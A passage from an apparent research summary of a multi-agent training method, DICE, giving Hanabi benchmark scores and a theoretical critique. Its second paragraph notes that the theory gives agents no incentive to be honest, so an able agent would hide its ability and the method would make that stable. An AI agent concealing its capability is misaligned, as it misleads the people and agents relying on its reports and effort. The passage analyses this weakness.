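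The gains were larger on Hanabi, where agents hold different information. The trained 32-billion-parameter version scored 22.8, while debating models with 235 billion parameters scored 18.6. In a separate Hanabi test with smaller models, removing the reward for randomness lowered the score from 18.7 to 14.3. Xie and colleagues directly estimated whether $\alpha$ exceeded $L_c$ only in this setting, and found that it did after about 20 rounds of learning.

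The theory also allows separate rewards, but nothing in it gives agents an incentive to be honest. In the example with ten tasks, an able agent that volunteers still does all the work, at a cost of 10. At a low temperature, the agent would therefore almost always hide its ability, and DICE would make that behaviour stable.
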